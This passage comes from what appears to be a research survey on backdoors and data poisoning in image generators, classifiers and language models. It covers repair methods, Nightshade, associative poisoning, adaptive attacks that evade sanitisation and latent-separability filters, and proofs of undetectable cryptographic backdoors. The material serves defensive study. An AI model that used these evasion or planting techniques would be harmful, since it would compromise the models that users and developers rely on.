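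Ordinary reuse doesn't remove these backdoors quickly. Further fine-tuning weakened Hydra gradually, and fine-tuning with a LoRA weakened it less than updating all the weights. Hydra still succeeded 89% of the time after attackers using five other methods modified the same model.

### Rewriting the prompt

A service can also try to stop a trigger from working without detecting it. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite every prompt before it reaches the generator. It chooses words that are distant in meaning but describe something that looks similar, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee", because a backdoor often also responds to phrases close in meaning to its trigger. For instance, when the trigger was "beautiful cat", "pretty neko" still produced the zebra the attacker had chosen. PEPPER also adds small details, since several attacks weaken in longer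 prompts.

In a test, an EvilEdit backdoor still succeeded every time after synonym replacement and 99% to 100% of the time after simple paraphrasing, but PEPPER reduced its success rate to 1% or less. PEPPER also stopped both Rickrolling triggers on realistic captions, while UFID left success rates between 28% and 71%. A small open language model did PEPPER's rewriting nearly as well as GPT-4.1.

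PEPPER's main failure was against a VillanDiffusion backdoor triggered by "latte coffee", which still succeeded 73% to 81% of the time. UFID stopped that attack completely on its own, so a service might run both defences. EvilEdit's near-zero success rates on longer captions are not evidence that PEPPER works, because EvilEdit had already failed on those captions without any defence.

The rewriting affects everyone who uses the service. It adds details to the pictures that nobody asked for, and image quality was usually somewhat worse than with T2IShield. The backdoor also remains in the model, so anyone who downloads the weights and runs them without PEPPER is unprotected. Chew and colleagues did not test PEPPER against backdoors trained to survive long prompts, or on generators other than Stable Diffusion.

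### Unlearning a backdoor

A defender who has identified a trigger can try to make the model unlearn its meaning using UCE or REFACT, two concept-editing methods that change what a chosen phrase refers to. However, if the attacker has made "beautiful dog" produce a zebra, erasing the phrase stops the model from drawing the zebra but also leaves it unable to draw a beautiful dog.

Wang, Gu and colleagues propose a way to repair a poisoned model using one prompt their detector has flagged, without identifying the trigger words. A language model expands the prompt into 100 variants that keep the original wording. A second image generator, which only has to behave normally on the flagged prompt, produces the correct picture for each variant. The defender then fine-tunes the poisoned model towards these pictures and away from its own, only at the steps where the detector found a disturbance. This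 takes about three minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

The table gives attack success rates on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The last column gives the average FID on ordinary prompts, which measures how much the images differ statistically from those of a clean model (lower is better).

| Repair | BadT2I, one-token trigger | BadT2I, sentence trigger | EvilEdit | Personalisation attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
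| None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 92.9% | 42.9 |
| REFACT | 0.5% | 74.5% | 37.3% | 81.7% | 43.0 |
| UCE | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 91.4% | 90.2 |
| Backdoor Sentinel | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 42.4 |

Fine-tuning only on the disturbed steps worked better than fine-tuning on all steps. For the sentence trigger, the same amount of training on all steps left the attack's success rate at 41.8%. Bringing the rate close to zero took four times as much training and reduced the quality of ordinary images more.

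Wang, Gu and colleagues argue that a company should repair a poisoned model because replacing it would lose whatever the company had taught it. The FID here measures how close the repaired model is to the original Stable Diffusion, so it doesn't show whether the model has kept those additions. The second generator was also clean Stable Diffusion v1.4, so in these tests the defender already had a clean copy of the model that the attacker had poisoned.

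The repair also depends on detecting a triggered prompt. One flagged prompt may be enough to remove one backdoor, but a model with 500 backdoors might need 500 flagged prompts, unless removing one backdoor also suppresses others, as sometimes happens in language models.

### Nightshade and induced copying

Nightshade, an attack that Shan and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrupts the images a model generates for a targeted concept, whoever the user is. It alters training pictures so slightly that people barely notice, but a model trained on them learns to associate the concept with features of a different one. For example, altered pictures of dogs with accurate captions might make the model's dogs look more like cats. The attack doesn't need a trigger in the prompt, so monitoring prompts for triggers can't detect it. The damage also spreads to related concepts.

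Wang, Zhang and colleagues included Nightshade in their tests of accumulated attacks, which give some idea of the damage to the rest of the model. When 50 pairs of concepts were attacked, human judges found that 83.2% of pictures from clean prompts still matched the prompt. With 500 pairs, only 59.1% did. The exact figures are uncertain because the team sampled 100 pictures per model and only one person judged each picture, but the decline is too large to be chance. It suggests that many artists working independently could damage a model beyond the concepts they target.

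Other poisoning attacks make a model reproduce a copyrighted image. SilentBadDiffusion, an attack from 2024, spreads parts of the image over many training samples, each with an accurate caption for its part. When a prompt mentions the parts together, the model generates an image close to the original. Developers who search the training data for copies of the whole image may find none. They could detect the copying by comparing outputs with a list of copyrighted works, but only for works on the list.

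Defences against Nightshade mainly target the training images. Filters that compare images with their captions may catch some poisoned images before training. LightShed (Foerster et al., 2025) trains a network to recognise the changes that Nightshade and similar tools make to images, then subtracts those changes.

### Protective poisoning and the tools that strip it

Whether LightShed counts as a defence or an attack depends on who is using it. Artists use Nightshade because they have few other ways to enforce a refusal. Crawlers can ignore a website's request to stay away, and an artist who discovers the copying later may not be able to afford a lawsuit. Poisoned pictures make unlicensed collection riskier without affecting anyone who only looks at them. From this point of view, a tool that removes the poison lets companies take work that artists have refused to give them.

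Developers have reasonable objections. A picture can be copied far from the page where the artist posted it, and a researcher or small company may receive it in a dataset they believe is licensed. The people who use the damaged model had no part in collecting the data. Someone with no artwork to protect could also use the technique to corrupt a concept that matters for safety, such as a road sign in pictures that another company uses to train vehicles.

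Much of this conflict disappears if the developer detects altered pictures and discards them instead of cleaning them, which protects the model and respects the artist's refusal. A developer who has a licence can ask the artist for the unaltered file. Cleaning is necessary only when the developer wants to train on a picture and cannot get an unaltered copy from its owner, and in such cases the developer often lacks permission too. The argument for cleaning is stronger when the owner has given permission but no longer has the original.

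### Associative poisoning

In November 2025, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, described an attack that changes how often two features appear together while leaving the frequency of each unchanged. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of training pictures in which feature 1 has value $i$ and feature 2 has value $j$, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The attack changes the four shares by the same amount $\varepsilon$:

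$$P_{00} \to P_{00}+\varepsilon,\quad P_{01}\to P_{01}-\varepsilon,\quad P_{10}\to P_{10}-\varepsilon,\quad P_{11}\to P_{11}+\varepsilon$$

The overall share of pictures with feature 1 is $P_{10}+P_{11}$, so the two changes cancel. The same happens for feature 2. If the features were originally independent, with frequencies $p$ and $q$, their correlation becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}.$$

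Suppose 1,000 portraits include 500 smiling people and 500 people in hats, with 250 portraits in each of the four combinations. If the attacker alters 200 portraits so that 350 show both features and 350 show neither, then $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the correlation rises from 0 to 0.4. The set still has 500 smiling people and 500 people in hats. A model trained on these portraits will tend to put hats on smiling people, but any single picture will look normal. The harm comes when somebody uses the generated pictures as data, for instance to train a medical classifier that then relies on a false association.

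Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on Diffusion StyleGAN and DDPM-IP, using datasets of faces and food. The attack substantially shifted the associations in the generated pictures but left image quality and the frequency of each feature about the same. Neither model generates pictures from written prompts, so the effect on a system like Stable Diffusion is unknown.

They examined existing defences and concluded that none could counter the attack. A defender who knew how often every pair of features occurred in the clean data could detect the attack by counting pairs. With 1,000 features, that means checking 499,500 pairs, and an attacker may choose a feature that nobody has labelled. The defender also needs a clean dataset for comparison, because strong associations are common in real photographs (people in ski goggles usually stand near snow) and are not evidence of tampering.

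The paper contrasts associative poisoning with backdoor attacks on generative models, which it says all require some control of training. This claim is too broad, because Souly and colleagues, whom the paper cites, planted backdoors in language models by poisoning data alone. The contrast is fairer for the attacks on image models that researchers use to test detectors.

### Data-only attacks, newer generators and community add-ons

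The noise detector and the normal-dynamics detector both set their baseline by running clean prompts through the suspect model. If an attack has no trigger and affects every prompt, it also shifts that baseline, so these detectors have nothing unusual to find. BlackMirror avoids this problem because it compares the picture with the prompt. It could flag a logo that appears in picture after picture, since the logo could pass its persistence check. It would miss an association that puts hats on 70% of smiling people, because it requires an almost certain mismatch across all five pictures. These are predictions based on how the detectors work, since they were tested on attacks with triggers.

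Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt-α raise a different difficulty because they replace the older denoising network with a transformer, the architecture that language models use. Wang, Gu and colleagues had to change what their detector measures before it would work on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. It then detected two versions of BadT2I with 76.7% and 85.4% accuracy. NaviT2I did no better than guessing on the same model, though Li, Liu and colleagues report that its accuracy was about 84% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and about 86% on PixArt-α. Their own detector's 91.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is encouraging, but the attack was Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder, so the result does not show whether the detector would recognise a backdoor inside the transformer itself. Hydra succeeded 94.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

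The evidence for community add-ons comes from one attack, MasqLoRA, which Li, Liu and colleagues detected with about 98% accuracy on both Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL. However, users often load several LoRAs at once, and a harmless one also changes how a picture develops. The noise detector already needs a new baseline when a user changes one setting, so a detector might need another for each combination of add-ons. Twenty LoRAs can form 190 pairs. It is unknown whether a detector could learn a baseline that covers all combinations and still detect a backdoor. It is also unknown whether any detector could detect a backdoor in a transformer-based generator when the attacker controlled only the training data.

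## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Most of the detection and repair rates reported so far come from attacks that existed before the defence did. An adaptive test reverses the order: the testers study how the defence works and then design an attack to get past it. Let $S(a, D)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $D$. An ordinary test reports the average of $S$, or at best its maximum, over a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive test looks for

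$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} S(a, D),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains everything the attacker could do within stated limits, such as poisoning at most 3% of the data. Nobody can search all of $\mathcal{A}$, so even a careful adaptive test gives only a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve.

Testing a defence against more existing attacks shows how widely it applies, not how well it withstands an attacker who knows it. If ten attacks all leave the same trace, a filter that looks for that trace will catch all ten, so the tenth result adds little to the first. Oracle defences test the opposite case from an adaptive attack, because the defender knows the attacker's plan.

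### Who moves last

The freedom an adaptive test should give the attacker depends on whether the attacker or the defender can still change their plan after seeing the other's. The table covers the web publisher, the model publisher, and one kind of dataset supplier, a customer who uploads data to an online fine-tuning service. This customer is in an unusually strong position for a dataset supplier because they can then use the resulting model.

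| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Who moves last | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Published filters and datasets, but not which filter the developer will use | The developer, who can choose a filter after collecting the content | One per data collection, with little or no feedback |
| Fine-tuning customer | Whether the service accepted the data, and how the resulting model behaves | The customer, until the service changes its screening or closes the account | Many, limited by fees and bans |
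| Model publisher | Every published scanner, the weights and all the training data | The publisher against existing scanners, the downloader against later ones | Unlimited in private before release, none on copies that people already have |

The number of attempts an attacker can make can matter as much as the quality of the defence. Suppose a service's screening stops 95% of poisoned uploads. A customer who makes 20 independent attempts has a $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ chance of getting at least one through, and one who learns from each rejection should do better. The same screening would hinder an attacker who publishes poisoned web pages much more, because they may wait a year to find out whether an attempt worked.

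A model publisher can run a published scanner on successive versions of a backdoored model and release only a version that passes. A clean result from a well-known scanner is therefore weaker evidence than the scanner's published detection rate suggests. However, the publisher cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded, so those copies are worth scanning again whenever a new method appears.

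### Filters that failed once attackers knew them

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters that remove unusual samples before training. Two measured a sample's distance from the average of its class, and a third measured its distance from its nearest neighbours. The fourth measured how badly a model fitted the sample, and the fifth measured how far the sample lay outside the data's main directions of variation. All the existing attacks tested failed against these filters.

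They then designed attacks that treated the filter's rule as a constraint:

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(\hat\theta; D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_p \subseteq F, \;\; |D_p| = \epsilon\,|D_c|$$

Here $D_c$ and $D_p$ are the clean and poisoned samples, $F$ is the set of samples the filter accepts, $\hat\theta$ is the model the defender trains, and $L$ is its error on test data. With the filters in place and $\epsilon = 3\%$, the attacks raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The nearest-neighbour filter failed because the attack placed poisoned samples close together, so each had neighbours and looked normal.

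Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and full knowledge of the training procedure. Few real attackers have all three, but they argue that a defence should hold even against one who does. Their models were simple linear classifiers and their attacks only raised overall error, so the figures do not apply to language models. The method applies more widely, since a tester can turn any filter with a computable score into a constraint on the attack.

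Spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on poisoned and clean samples forming separate groups in a model's internal representations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed this separation for six existing attacks on image classifiers. They then built two attacks that alter only the training data to prevent this separation. They left the correct labels on some pictures with the trigger, so the model could not rely on the trigger alone, and made the triggers in the training data weaker and more varied than the one the attacker would use later.

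The best filter tested, SPECTRE, removed 96.4% to 100% of the poison from the six existing attacks. It removed 6.9% of the poison from one of the two new attacks and none from the other. After filtering and retraining, the existing attacks succeeded at most 7.7% of the time, while the new ones succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time.

Varying an existing attack would not have revealed this weakness. When the researchers cut the number of poisoned pictures in one of the six attacks from 150 to 50, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them and the attack succeeded only 8.7% of the time. From this result alone, a tester would have concluded that the filter could handle subtler attacks too.

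Evading the filter had a different drawback for each attack. Without any defence, the first succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the attack it was based on. Adding more correctly labelled pictures hid the poison completely but eventually lowered the success rate to 56.5%. The second attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, only slightly less than a comparable existing attack, but its triggers were easier for a person to see. Both attacks became much easier to detect when the researchers used 1,000 poisoned pictures, so the filter still limited how much poison an attacker could safely add.

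### Poison that nobody can revise

The order of moves can also favour the defender, as Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. The poisoners in their study are people protecting their privacy. They use tools called Fawkes and LowKey to subtly alter photographs before posting them, so that a facial recognition system trained on those pictures will later fail to recognise the people in them. The company that trains the system is technically the defender.

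Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game in which, each round, people post newly altered pictures and the company adds them to its collection. The company can change its training method at any time and apply the new one to everything it has collected, but people cannot change pictures it already holds. Each alteration must therefore work against every later training method. Because faces change slowly, the company can also ignore new pictures and rely on old ones that it knows how to handle.

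The researchers tested two ways the company could respond. In the first, it runs the public tool on pictures of other people and trains a model to recognise both the altered and the original versions. An ordinary model had an error rate of between 55% and 77% for users of the tools, compared with 8% for everyone else. The retrained model recognised users of the tools as accurately as everyone else. A separate detector identified altered pictures with precision and recall of 99.8%.

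In the second, the company waits for a better model without studying the tools. The updated version of Fawkes completely defeated the model it targeted but failed against two newer ones, MagFace and a version of CLIP. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against CLIP. Switching tools did not restore protection either. When half of a person's pictures had the original Fawkes alteration and half had the updated one, the error rate was only 6%, even on the model the update targeted.

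These results are weaker evidence that poison becomes less effective over time than they appear, because MagFace came out a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The results do show that poison often fails on a model it was not designed for, even one that already exists. An experiment on image classification gives better evidence. The researchers altered test pictures to fool four models available in 2015, and the alterations fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

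A developer that filters web text also acts after the attacker, but gains less from doing so. The facial recognition company could replace one component and reuse its old pictures, whereas a language-model developer who finds a better filter has to repeat expensive training to benefit from it. The company could also download the poisoning tools and generate as many poisoned examples as it liked. A developer usually has no sample of an unknown attacker's work, and cannot ignore new web pages for years without the model falling out of date. Poisoned text also does not always need to match a particular model, since the same kind of backdoor worked at every model size that Souly and colleagues tried. Acting after the attacker therefore helps with stored data that has not yet been used for training, but helps much less afterwards.

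### Three recent tests by the designers of the defence

Papers that present a new defence now often include a short adaptive test. The three defences discussed here protect image encoders or classifiers, so their tests offer only indirect evidence about language models and image generators. They are useful mainly for showing how such tests can go wrong.

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) protects encoders, which turn pictures into embeddings. A backdoored encoder gives any picture containing the trigger an embedding close to that of the attacker's chosen target, such as a banana. DEFUSE uses a diffusion model to generate a new picture from the embedding and checks whether it resembles the original. If the original shows a dog and the new picture shows a banana, DEFUSE flags the original.

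In the adaptive test, the attacker has full access to the detector and makes small changes to the picture until the redrawn version resembles it more closely. This reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.78, compared with 0.90 to 0.997 for three ordinary attacks. When the defenders added random noise to the pictures first, the AUROC rose to 0.90.

The test's main strength is that it attacks the exact measurement the detector relies on. But the researchers added noise in response to this attack and do not report a second attack by someone who knows about the noise. Such an attacker could look for changes that still work when noise is present, so the 0.90 result applies to an attacker who does not know about it. The researchers also do not report how often the altered pictures still activated the backdoor. If the changes broke the backdoor, the attacker gained nothing by evading detection.

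Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a way to clean a dataset in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*. Their method flags a picture if CLIP gives its label a low probability, or if the suspect model learned it unusually easily. It then retrains the model to keep what it learned from the trusted pictures and unlearn the flagged ones. On a standard dataset, this reduced the average success rate of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%.

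Their adaptive tests used five variants of published attacks. Three weakened or partly hid the trigger at random, much as Qi and colleagues did, to make the poisoned pictures harder to learn. The other two mixed features from two classes in one picture and labelled it as a third class, to confuse CLIP. The defence cut the attacks' success rates from between 77.7% and 100% to at most 2.4%.

The mixed pictures were a poor choice of attack. Xu and colleagues explain that CLIP may confuse the two classes in the picture but still gives the third a low probability, which is what the method checks. A stronger test would have searched directly for poisoned pictures with normal scores on both checks. The worst result in the paper came from an existing attack that was not adapted to the defence. It still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence was applied to a dataset of house numbers, which CLIP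 classified correctly only 13.4% of the time. An attacker who knew about the defence could choose a task that CLIP does badly and leave the trigger unchanged.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence used during training. The defender attaches a small side branch to the classifier, on the theory that a model learns the link between trigger and label faster than it learns real features, and that the simpler branch will learn this link first. Extra training terms keep the branch and the classifier different, and the defender deletes the branch when training ends.

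Their three adaptive attacks target this theory. One makes the poisoned pictures slower to learn, another makes them harder for the side branch to learn, and the third makes their features resemble those of clean pictures. The attacker knows the model's architecture and has the clean data, but cannot control the final training run. The defence reduced the attacks' success rates from 99.99% to 0%, from 99.84% to 0.01%, and from 80.84% to 1.90%.

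The defence may explain little of these results. The attacker tuned each trigger on a practice model, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the attacks' failure to triggers that transferred poorly to a newly trained one. If so, the same poison might also have failed on a new model with no defence, but the paper does not report that comparison. The accuracy figures add to this doubt. In the first test, the undefended model classified 88.2% of clean pictures correctly, while the same architecture reached 93% to 95% in the paper's ordinary tests without a defence. The 99.99% may therefore come from the attacker's short practice run.

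Their other experiments suggest a better attack. When they made the side branch smaller or larger, two existing attacks with complex triggers succeeded 65% to 86% of the time, compared with about 1% at the chosen size. An attacker who knows the size of the branch could look for a trigger slightly too complex for it.

The three defences may still be good, but these papers do not give enough evidence to tell. Their designers chose the attacks and had little reason to spend months breaking their own work, so a failed adaptive attack could reflect a strong defence or a weak attempt.

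### A procedure for a fair test

A fair test has to make a weak attempt easy to recognise. The following steps would deal with most of the problems above.

1. State what the attacker knows, what they can change, how many attempts they get and who moves last. The order should match the real situation. In a test of a web filter, the defender may adjust the filter after the attackers submit their poison. In a test of a fine-tuning service, the attackers should see each decision and try again.
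2. Attack the signal that the defence relies on. The testers write down what the defence measures, then search for poison that keeps the measurement normal while still teaching the target behaviour. If the defence has several parts, including any countermeasure added during the test, the attack must address all of them together.
3. Check that the attack still works. The testers train a new model on the final poisoned data without the defence and measure the attack success rate there. If it is already low, the test provides no evidence for the defence.
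4. Report the attacker's costs and the worst case. Costs include extra poisoned samples, computing time, a less reliable backdoor and visible damage to the output. Averages hide the result that matters most: SPECTRE left the six existing attacks with an average success rate of about 3%, and adding the two adaptive attacks raises it only to 23%, although one of them succeeded 94.8% of the time.
5. Have outsiders attack the defence. The designers fix the method and publish the code, and other teams get a stated budget and a reward for breaking it. If the designers then change the defence, the outsiders attack the new version.

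The second step is harder for some defences than for others. An attacker can calculate how a small change to a picture will affect DEFUSE's score and use the result to improve the attack. If a filter retrained a model on each candidate dataset, every attempt would take a lot of computing power. That would hinder an attacker who has little of it, but a tester with a small computing budget might mistake the difficulty for security. Publishing the budget lets readers judge whether the tester tried hard enough to break the defence.

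Keeping a defence secret does not replace testing it against an attacker who knows it. Secrecy can help against an attacker who publishes poisoned web pages, who may never learn which filter a developer uses. But a fine-tuning customer can learn a good deal about hidden screening from what it accepts and rejects.

### Defences that still cost the attacker something

Few defences will stop every attacker who knows them, but a defence can still be worth using if attackers must give up a lot to evade it. In adaptive tests on generative models from 2026, evading Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison method made a language model's backdoor unreliable, and evading Backdoor Sentinel's noise detector damaged an image generator's pictures. By contrast, alternating between two wordings got most of the poison past TraceGuard, though the attack still seldom succeeded. The designers of each defence ran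 these tests themselves, so outsiders might find ways to evade the defences while giving up less.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that some defences measure something the attack needs and others do not. An attacker can easily vary poisoned samples, because they do not have to resemble one another to implant a backdoor. However, a trigger must change what happens inside the model to change its output, and hiding that internal change completely may be impossible without weakening the backdoor. This would favour defences that examine a model's behaviour over those that look for odd samples, but the evidence is limited. Qi and colleagues' second attack hid its effect on the model's internal representations fairly well and remained almost as effective.

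For data-only attackers, a simple measure of cost would be

$$c = \frac{N_{\text{known defence}}}{N_{\text{no defence}}},$$

where each $N$ is the smallest number of poisoned samples that reaches the same attack success rate. If 250 documents are enough without a filter and $c$ is 10, a web publisher would need 2,500. A model publisher can add ten times as much poison at almost no cost, so for that attacker the loss of reliability or quality is a better measure. None of the tests described here measures $c$ for a filter on language-model data, so it is still unknown which filters would remain expensive to evade after their designers published them.

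## Defending against attacks nobody has described yet

An adaptive test covers attackers who study a defence, but it only includes attack methods that the testers can think of. Researchers often call a defence "attack-agnostic" to suggest that it would also work against other methods. They use the term for three claims, some of which have much stronger evidence than others.

### Three meanings of "attack-agnostic"

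The weakest claim of protection against unknown attacks is that the defender does not need to know the trigger. A stronger one is that the defender does not need to know the target behaviour either. The strongest is that the defence assumes nothing about the attack method, including how the poison gets in, what the poisoned samples have in common or what trace the backdoor leaves in the model.

Published defences usually support only one of the two weaker claims, and even then depend on an assumption about the method. Microsoft's scanner needs no information about the trigger, but it relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples. Planting a second backdoor and then removing it can disable an unknown trigger, but this works reliably only if both backdoors have the same target behaviour. Activation-matched fine-tuning works without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour, but the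 auditor needs a clean related model.

Some assumptions are so common that papers hardly discuss them. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and described access to a clean held-out dataset as standard. They also found that researchers had tested the vast majority of defences only against attacks that mislabel the poisoned samples.

### Why every detector needs an assumption

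Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no detector can justify the strongest claim. Their argument has four premises:

1. A trigger is a feature of the input like any other, a yes-or-no property such as "contains a hat".
2. A backdoor is a link between that feature and an output, which the model learns from the samples that have the feature.
3. Ordinary datasets also contain rare features that strongly predict one output.
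4. A defender who assumes nothing about natural data or about the attack has only the dataset to go on, and a planted link can look the same there as a natural one.

No method can therefore flag every planted link and spare every natural one. To illustrate this, the researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and kept the correct labels. The trained classifier then tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball", even though nobody had planted that backdoor.

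These demonstrations used image classifiers and don't prove the claim for all datasets, but the reasoning also applies to generative models. The associative poisoning described earlier, which puts hats on smiling people, is hard to detect for this reason.

The fourth premise is the most questionable, because most defenders know something. A developer knows that unpoisoned web pages do not teach a model to write gibberish after a fixed phrase, and would want to remove the link between the phrase and the gibberish even if it arose by accident. The argument matters most when a model might also learn the target behaviour, such as a preference for one company, from unpoisoned data.

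Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and each assumption suggests a way to defeat the defence.

| Assumption | Use in defence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples form separate groups inside the model | Finding outliers among internal representations | The attacker designs poison that mixes with the clean samples |
| The trigger has a limited size or shape | Searching for a small change that alters the output | The trigger is large but looks natural, like the hat |
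| Poisoned samples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Finding samples that do not help the model with the rest | The poisoned samples have correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good performance | Limiting the influence of any small group of samples | The model needs features that appear in only a few samples |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on samples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training samples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

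$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A working trigger has no effect when the training data contains no poisoned samples and a large effect when it contains all of them, so $g_\phi$ must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature present in as many samples were stronger, it would make a better trigger. An attacker therefore cannot easily violate this assumption without weakening the attack, which is not true of the assumptions in the table.

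The researchers tested the idea in eight settings on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures. For each setting, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data to estimate each sample's influence, then removed the most suspicious 10% or 20%. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

In one setting the assumption failed at first because even half the dataset contained more than enough poison to implant the backdoor. An extra poisoned sample therefore changed nothing, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets solved the problem, but the researchers could see it because they knew which samples were poisoned. It would also be infeasible to train 100,000 copies of a large language model, and text is full of strong natural features, such as the fixed wording that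 follows the opening line of a software licence.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a limit on inspecting the finished model. Their attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a client, such as a bank that screens loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier reverses its decision. "Undetectable" means that no test running in polynomial time can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. (Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for a practical computation.)

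One construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's normal decision. A client who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to notice anything. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A client who can read the weights might recognise the checker, but still could not find an input that activates it.

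Their other construction hides the backdoor even from a client who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws the weights $g_i$ at random, keeps them fixed and learns only the $w_i$. The attacker follows the same procedure on the same data but draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to $x$ then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the decision. A client would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard to tell the two distributions apart. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network relies on a different hardness assumption.

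These theorems concern classifiers, but they are still a serious warning to anyone who downloads a model from a stranger. A clean scan cannot prove that the model is safe if its publisher could have used a construction of this kind.

### What a data-only attacker can hide

Neither result settles the case of a data-only attacker and a large language model. Khaddaj and colleagues show that the defender must make some assumption, but not that every reasonable assumption fails. In the 2022 theorems, the attacker adds components to the model or chooses the random numbers used in training, and a data-only attacker can do neither. The stronger construction also leaves its hidden layer untrained, but developers train all the layers of a language model at length. Goldwasser and colleagues did not show whether that backdoor could survive such training.

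They also suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral defences can find them. Qi and colleagues later weakened this argument by evading such defences while altering only the training data. However, evading today's filters does not prove that an attack would evade every possible test.

If a backdoor's trigger rule were as secure as a digital signature, the attacker could make endless new triggers while nobody else could work out the rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot install such a rule if the rule reaches the model only through the labels, meaning which training inputs are paired with the target behaviour.

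The proof treats the attacker's training run as a way of learning the rule. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample $S$ using $V$, the training procedure turns $S$ into a model, and a check $B$ determines whether the model shows the target behaviour on $x$. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

is a program that has learned $V$ from examples. If the backdoor fails on a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the program's error rate is at most the larger of the two. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can repeat the procedure and expect an equally good copy of the rule. If the rule were too hard for any efficient program to learn, training could not have installed it in the first place.

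Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both the attacker's and the defender's models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but had not learned the rule.

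The theorem requires the defender to have the weights, know the training procedure and have labelled examples of triggers from the attacker's distribution. The last condition is the hardest to meet when nobody has described the attack. Kaneko tried to meet it with an older form of trigger inversion. When triggers consisted of three to eight strings that all had to appear together, the defender typically needed about three times as many samples as with exact labels. With ten strings, most runs failed. The search looked for inputs that would produce the known target response, so it was attack-agnostic only in the weakest sense. The theorem covers reconstructing a rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and it excludes poison whose inputs the attacker has tailored to a secret key.

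A data-only attack can still be invisible to a particular kind of test. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied kernel regression, a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. He assumed that the poisoned samples form a tight cluster and dominate the model's output at the trigger. If the poison changes that output by $\Delta f$, it leaves a spike in the curvature of the model's loss, which spectral tests can look for. For the usual exponential kernel, the size of the spike is

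$$\Lambda = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4}(\Delta f)^2,$$

where $r$ is the distance between the trigger input and the cluster, and $\ell$ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. When $r$ is much smaller than $\ell$, the effect $\Delta f$ hardly depends on $r$. Moving the trigger ten times closer therefore reduces the spike to a hundredth of its size while the attack stays about as strong.

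Granziol's proof shows that a poison can be strong enough to work but too weak for a spectral test to detect. It concerns only this one trace, so other tests may still find such poison. The experiments used image classifiers.

Granziol also proves that training the model to be less sensitive to small changes in its input weakens these attacks, even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. But the model then fits all its training data less well.

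### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

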